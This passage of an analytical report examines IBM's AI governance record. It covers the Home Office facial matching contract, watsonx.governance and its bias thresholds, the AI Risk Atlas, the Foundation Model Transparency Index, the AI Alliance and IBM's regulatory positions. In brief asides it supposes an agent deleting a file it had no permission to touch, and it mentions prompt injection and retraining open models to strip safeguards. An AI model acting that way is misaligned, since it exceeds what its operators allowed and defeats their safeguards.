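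Whether the platform would amount to mass surveillance is harder to judge. None of the stages the Home Office listed suggests live scanning of crowds, so the published plan is consistent with Mufti's statement about video. His description of the platform as a tool for identifying suspects is less complete. It fits the people whom officers search for, but the fourth stage adds the passport collection, and most passport applicants are not suspected of anything. The award notice does not state that the police could search those photographs. If they could, a large part of the British population would be permanently open to facial recognition searches, and many people would call that mass surveillance even without street cameras.

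Mahmoudi's argument does not depend on that detail. If every one-to-many search violates human rights, the contract breaches the letter's commitment on human rights however carefully the Home Office uses the platform. But Krishna never accepted that premise, and treated police use as an open question. IBM came closer to it in September 2020, when it warned about one-to-many matching, which is what the platform does. The company said only that this type was the most likely to be misused, and did not promise to avoid it.

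The critics have a stronger case about what IBM let people believe than about what the letter said. If Consumer Reports paraphrased the spokesperson correctly, IBM said it would stop selling facial recognition products and work only on recognizing objects. A contract to install face matching for immigration officers and the police is very hard to reconcile with that. Buolamwini and much of the press praised IBM for leaving the business, and IBM does not appear to have explained to them that it might still build such systems for governments. On the public evidence, IBM has kept the narrow promise in Krishna's letter but not the broader one that its spokespeople appeared to make.

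IBM does not appear to have said whether its ethics board reviewed the Home Office contract. The project involved police and immigration work and a technology IBM had publicly renounced, so a focal point is unlikely to have cleared it alone. If the board did approve the contract, its reasons would show more about how it interprets IBM's principles than the 2020 withdrawal does.

### The platform in 2025 and 2026

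The Home Office does not appear to have published any notice ending or changing IBM's contract, whose initial term runs until June 27, 2028. It has meanwhile gone ahead with facial matching for the police. Its *Strategic Facial Matching API and associated Services* (2024) outlined a new national service, beginning with searches of recorded images. The ministry also wanted to let officers use smartphones to search for a person's face.

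The algorithm intended for this service comes from Idemia, a French biometrics company. Home Office's *Accuracy and equitability evaluation of Idemia facial recognition algorithm* (2025) describes the National Physical Laboratory's tests of its accuracy and bias. In *Police* (2026), a written answer to Parliament, the minister Sarah Jones put the government's investment in the national system at £26 million. She said the laboratory had found settings at which the algorithm showed no statistically significant bias, and that the police would test the service in the coming months before the government decided on a wider rollout.

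Neither the 2024 notice nor the minister's answer mentions IBM. The 2023 contract describes its third stage as preparation for "Strategic Facial Matching for Law Enforcement", the new project's name, so the police searches may well run on IBM's platform, though the Home Office could have changed its plans since. If they do run on it, Idemia's software will compare the faces and IBM will run the surrounding system. Krishna's sentence about "IBM" software does not rule out that arrangement.

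## How did IBM turn its principles into a product, an alliance and a policy position?

On December 5, 2023, IBM began selling its AI governance software, watsonx.governance, and, with Meta, launched the AI Alliance, a coalition for open AI development. By then it had also spent several years urging governments to regulate the uses of AI rather than the technology itself. These actions fit both IBM's published principles and its commercial interests, since it makes its money by helping other organizations adopt AI.

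### From research tools to watsonx.governance

Before generative AI became common, IBM's researchers developed ways to measure the fairness, explainability, privacy and robustness of predictive models. *AI Risk Atlas* (Bagehorn, Brimijoin et al., 2025), a paper by IBM researchers, describes how this work grew into a series of free, open-source toolkits. One of them, AI Fairness 360, helps developers measure and reduce bias. The toolkits did not give a developer's employer a record of whether anyone had run the tests.

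IBM's factsheets document how a model works and performs. Montgomery compared them to nutrition labels when she testified to the Senate in 2023. Watson OpenScale, a commercial product, monitored models after customers had put them into use. Both were forerunners of watsonx.governance, in which IBM combined measurement, documentation and monitoring. IBM (2023) said the software would cover models from other companies and open-source communities as well as IBM's own, and a senior vice president called it a "one-stop-shop".

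A bank that wants a model to decide loan applications would use the software roughly as follows. Staff enter the model in an inventory and answer a questionnaire about its intended use, which helps them identify the risks. As they develop the model, the software stores information about it. Once the model is in use, the software checks it for bias and for drift, a gradual change in the model's inputs or accuracy that might happen if a recession changed who applied for loans. The stored records serve as evidence for auditors and regulators.

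Like IBM's own ethics review, the process starts from a particular use. But IBM's ethics board can refuse a project, whereas a customer of watsonx.governance decides for itself how much risk to accept and what to do about a warning.

### What a bias alert leaves open

If the bank's model approves 60% of applicants from one group and 45% from another, the ratio of the two rates is 45 divided by 60, or 0.75. The software alerts the bank's staff if the bank has set the threshold at 0.8, a common choice. That threshold comes from US hiring guidelines, which generally treat a selection rate below four-fifths of the highest group's rate as evidence of adverse impact.

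The bank can see from the alert that the gap is large, but not why it exists. Applicants in the second group may have lower incomes or more debt. Even then, someone has to decide whether the bank may rely on those differences if they partly result from past discrimination. The ratio also doesn't reflect sample size. Approving 12 of 20 applicants in one group and 9 of 20 in the other gives 0.75, and so does approving 6,000 and 4,500 from groups of 10,000 each, but only the first gap could easily be due to chance.

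Clearing the alert also doesn't show that the bank has treated anyone better. The bank could bring the ratio to 0.8 by raising the second group's approval rate to 48%, or by cutting the first group's rate to 56%, which would help nobody. A different measure might compare approval rates only among people who would have repaid their loans. The same model could pass that test, but the bank would struggle to run it because it never learns whether the applicants it refused would have repaid.

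IBM's fairness pillar doesn't specify a number, but the software requires one, so the customer has to choose both the number and the groups to compare. This is an ethical judgment, even though it appears as a software setting.

### From a white paper to the AI Risk Atlas

The older toolkits did not cover problems specific to generative AI, such as invented facts and prompts that trick a model into ignoring its instructions. IBM's ethics board wrote a white paper on the opportunities and risks of foundation models, the large, general-purpose models behind generative AI. Bagehorn and colleagues say the paper was the foundation for the AI Risk Atlas, IBM's public catalogue of AI risks.

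In March 2025 the Atlas sorted risks into four categories by where they arise: a model's inputs, its operation (inference), its outputs, and non-technical matters. A typical entry, on hallucination, defines the problem, explains why it matters, and links to the nearest equivalents in other catalogues, including "confabulation" in the framework from NIST, the US standards institute. IBM has since added a category for AI agents.

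IBM then made the catalogue part of the product. In December 2024, it announced that it had expanded the risk descriptions in watsonx.governance and added separate assessments for new models and new use cases (IBM, 2024). This is the clearest case of the board's work reaching IBM's customers, since a bank filling in the questionnaire now uses a list that grew out of the board's paper.

IBM also released Risk Atlas Nexus, a free set of tools that connects the Atlas to other catalogues, tests and remedies. Some of the tools use a language model to pick out the risks most relevant to a project, or to help staff answer compliance questionnaires. Bagehorn and colleagues say this saves effort and reduces errors, but still consider human checks essential. But a questionnaire is useful partly because it makes someone think about who could be harmed, and a person who only approves a drafted answer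 may think about it less.

*The Eticas AI Risk Taxonomy* (2026) ranks the Atlas among the "most operationally serious" published frameworks. It also criticizes the Atlas for following the stages of a model's life, because regulators organize their rules by type of harm and companies have to do extra work to match the two. IBM's Nexus tools include the Eticas taxonomy, so the praise comes from a group with a link to IBM.

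### The product in 2026

By May 2026, IBM's *watsonx.governance* page presented the software as a way to oversee all of a company's AI. The page advertised an inventory that includes "shadow AI", meaning tools employees use without telling the people responsible for oversight. It also advertised links to more than 200 regulatory frameworks through partner companies, and controls that enforce a customer's policies on systems already in use.

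IBM has put much of its recent effort into agents. Unlike a loan model, which makes the same kind of decision repeatedly, an agent may take many steps, use other programs and act differently each time. In 2025, Verdict reported that watsonx.governance had gained checks on whether an agent answers the question ("answer relevance") and sticks to the material it was given ("context faithfulness"). These checks cover only part of the risk, since an agent could do well on both and still delete a file it had no permission to touch. IBM planned to add risk assessments for new agents and audit trails of their actions by June 27 of that year. It later connected the software to watsonx Orchestrate, its product for building and running agents, so that customers could monitor live agents.

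IBM said in its *Think 2026* (2026) announcement that the main difficulty was shifting from building agents to keeping thousands of them "governed and auditable" when different teams had built them on different platforms. IBM meant the new version of Orchestrate to address this, but it was still in private preview. Three days later, an anonymous user asked on the IBM Ideas Portal for watsonx.governance to support the operation of external agents. The request suggests that watsonx.governance did not fully cover other companies' agents, but a single request is weak evidence, since the user may have overlooked an existing feature.

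The only customer result on the product page is that Infosys, an Indian technology services company, achieved a "150% increase in operational efficiency" while handling more than 2,700 AI uses. The page does not explain how Infosys measured efficiency, and the figure does not show whether the software prevented any harm. IBM also uses "accountable" in an unusual sense on the page, promising to make AI systems accountable for delivering the expected business value rather than to make companies accountable to the people their systems affect.

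### Selling what it recommends

IBM has a direct commercial interest in persuading other organizations to govern AI. It sells them governance software, watsonx.governance, and when it launched the product it also advertised consultants skilled in "establishing AI ethics boards". IBM follows its account of its own ethics framework with descriptions of the software and the consulting service.

IBM also publishes research on the need for such products. In November 2026, *Sovranità digitale, allarme IBM* (Maci, 2026) described an IBM index of how well companies control their data, technology and AI. Only 26% of companies could demonstrate that control with solid evidence, and 94% had faced at least one problem in the previous three years. Six months earlier, IBM (2026) had announced new "governance and sovereignty controls" for sale. IBM therefore chose the questions and sells products to address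 the problem it found, though the findings may well be correct.

IBM replies that it uses its own tools, and so tests them before customers depend on them. It runs its internal compliance program partly on watsonx. This is an advantage, because a company with hundreds of thousands of employees will find faults that a small trial would miss. But IBM reports the results itself, and a tool that suits IBM, with its trained focal points and large legal department, may work less well at a company that has neither.

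### IBM's score for transparency

The best outside evidence about IBM's AI practices concerns its models rather than its governance software. The Foundation Model Transparency Index, produced by researchers at Stanford and other universities, scores companies on how much they disclose about their main AI model. In the December 2025 edition (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), IBM scored 95 out of 100 for Granite 3.3, the highest score in the index's three editions. The 13 companies in that edition averaged about 41.

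Each of the 100 indicators is worth one point. They fall into three domains, and IBM had the top score in all three.

| Domain | Examples of what the index covers | Points available | IBM | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Upstream | Training data, computing power, energy use | 34 | 34 | 9.2 |
| Model | Design, capabilities, risks, release | 30 | 28 | 13.8 |
| Downstream | Usage, policies, monitoring, accountability | 36 | 33 | 17.8 |

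IBM's full marks in the upstream domain are the most impressive part of the result. Most companies are secretive about training data, and two of the 13 earned no upstream points. IBM also disclosed six items that no other company did. It had promised this kind of disclosure in its 2018 principles, and this outside assessment largely confirmed a closely related claim.

Two researchers scored every indicator separately and agreed 89.4% of the time before they discussed the rest. IBM and six other companies prepared their own reports, and every company could respond to its initial score. Wan and colleagues found that companies that put more effort into the process scored considerably higher. The three highest scorers also all sell mainly to other companies, which may demand more documentation.

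The index measures disclosure and does not test whether a model is safe or fair. A company can earn some points by stating that it lacks a piece of information and naming the supplier that has it. One indicator covers whether an internal or external body reviews important issues before a model's release. IBM's ethics board could help it earn that point, but the point would not show that the board's decisions are good. No company, including IBM, adequately disclosed how far its training data overlapped with the tests used to evaluate its model. Such overlap can make a model look more capable than it is.

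### The AI Alliance

IBM's openness about Granite relates to its larger campaign for open AI. Developers of open models publish the weights, the numbers a model learns in training, so that anyone can download and run the model. When the AI Alliance launched, it announced more than 50 founding members and collaborators, including the chipmakers AMD and Intel, the model-sharing company Hugging Face, NASA, CERN and many universities. *Champion for Openness* gives the number as 57. Some already had close ties to IBM, such as Red Hat, which IBM owns, and the Partnership on AI, which it co-founded.

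The AI Alliance's members planned to develop tools for open AI, compare how well models run on different hardware, teach AI skills and inform the debate over regulation. Several leading AI companies did not join, including Google, Microsoft and Nvidia (Constellation Research, *IBM, Meta form AI Alliance*, 2023), as well as OpenAI and Anthropic. Weiss's *IBM, Meta, and more than 50 others launch alliance* (Fortune, 2023) presented the launch as a challenge to the dominant AI companies.

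Supporters of open models argue that outside researchers can study them directly, that small companies and universities can adapt them cheaply, and that customers depend less on a few suppliers. These are strong arguments for competition and research. They also suit IBM, which earns money from hosting, adapting and governing models whether or not it built them, because customers have more to spend on those services if good models are free.

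The main objection is that a developer can't recall weights once other people have copied them. If someone later finds that a model helps with cyberattacks, the developer can stop distributing it, but existing copies will keep working. Users can also retrain a model to remove its safeguards. With a hosted service, the developer can at least block a user or withdraw the model.

This objection is particularly awkward for IBM because its ethics board judges each use and each client. When IBM publishes a model's weights, strangers can use the model in ways the board will never see, and IBM may have no contract with them that could restrict those uses. IBM could withdraw its facial recognition products in 2020 because it controlled their sale, but it would have no similar way to withdraw Granite. For a fairly weak model, the risk may be small and the benefits of release worth it, but openness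 becomes harder to justify as models become more capable.

Meta's commitment to openness has become less certain. Mark Zuckerberg, its chief executive, wrote in July 2025 that the company would need to be careful about what it released openly. Meta's score in the transparency index also fell by 29 points between 2024 and 2025, to about half its earlier level, although the model assessed, Llama 4, had open weights. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) concludes that openness tends to accompany transparency but does not guarantee it. IBM and Meta, the Alliance's two founders, both published weights, but IBM disclosed far more about how it had made its model.

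### Precision regulation

IBM set out its policy of "precision regulation" in 2020. Montgomery explained it to a Senate subcommittee in May 2023 by comparing AI to a wrench, which can assemble a desk or an airplane. The rules for the two products depend on their use, she said, and not primarily on the wrench. She proposed four elements:

- stricter rules for riskier uses, such as decisions on credit, housing or employment;
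- clear guidance on which uses count as high-risk;
- disclosure to people when they are dealing with AI, and by developers about their models' training data and performance;
- impact assessments for high-risk uses, including tests for bias.

The comparison works well for a model that a bank adapts to judge loan applications, where the harm depends on how the bank uses it. It works less well for a general model that may help thousands of unknown users write malicious software. A law on use can punish those users if the police find them, but only rules for developers can require precautions before release. Montgomery did ask for some duties on developers, mainly to disclose information, but she also called it a "serious error" to respond to generative AI by regulating the technology apart from its uses.

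Montgomery wanted internal governance to be compulsory. Companies developing or using AI "must have (or be required to have)" a senior official for AI ethics and an ethics board or something similar. IBM already had both, so it would have had little to change, while its rivals and customers might have needed the software and advice it sells. She did not propose that these boards be independent or publish their decisions.

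Montgomery's written answers the following month, *Responses to Questions for Christina Montgomery* (2023), were more specific about enforcement. IBM wanted federal law to override state laws on similar concerns, and wanted government agencies to enforce it rather than individuals through lawsuits against companies. It saw no need for a new AI liability system, since courts could apply existing law in most cases. But it did not ask for immunity, and it opposed extending to AI the legal protection that websites have for content their users post.

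One national rule would be simpler for companies and could protect people in states that have no AI law. But it could remove stronger state protections. Illinois residents had sued IBM under a state law that individuals can enforce, over its collection of face images. Depending on its wording, a federal law of the kind IBM favored might have prevented similar suits over AI, leaving people to rely on an agency to act for them.

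IBM also opposed requiring a license to develop advanced AI. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had proposed licensing at the same Senate hearing. In September 2023 Arvind Krishna, IBM's chief executive, urged Congress to support open innovation instead. A licensing requirement could be expensive for small developers and very difficult to apply to open models, which anyone can modify. But it would let a regulator stop a dangerous model before its release, when it is still possible to keep the weights from spreading.

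### Pausing AI

Two months before the Senate hearing, an open letter signed by many AI researchers called for a six-month pause in training the most powerful systems. Montgomery told the senators that no pause was necessary because "these systems are within our control today". She wanted rules and company safeguards instead.

The debate resumed in the autumn of 2026, after Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for slower AI development. Francesca Rossi, by then IBM's global leader for responsible AI and AI governance, discussed his appeal with Covato (2026) in *Chi saprà costruire fiducia vincerà la sfida dell'IA*. She said safety and competitiveness do not conflict, and that trustworthy systems, rather than the most powerful ones, will give companies an advantage. She also saw room for the United States and China to agree on technical standards and testing, since no country wants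 AI that escapes control.

Rossi went further at an event held by the Italian news agency Adnkronos in November. In *Rossi (Ibm): "Rallentare lo sviluppo dell'Ai è impossibile"*, Pulcini (2026) quotes her as saying in Italian that "stopping or slowing a global process is impossible." She argued that proposals to slow new capabilities treat them as separate from governance, when developers could build the two together.

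IBM still opposes a pause, as it did in 2023, but its reason has changed. Montgomery argued that a pause was unnecessary because people controlled the systems, whereas Rossi argued that it was impossible. If that control were in doubt, being unable to pause would be a problem. Rossi is probably right that some developers would ignore a call for a worldwide halt. But a single company can delay a model, and governments might agree on narrower limits, much as she hopes they will agree on standards.

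Building governance into development is sensible whether or not anyone slows down. The decision is harder when a model is ready before its safeguards are. IBM's ethics board can refuse a project whose safeguards aren't ready, and the company made its 2020 decision on facial recognition without waiting for its competitors to agree.
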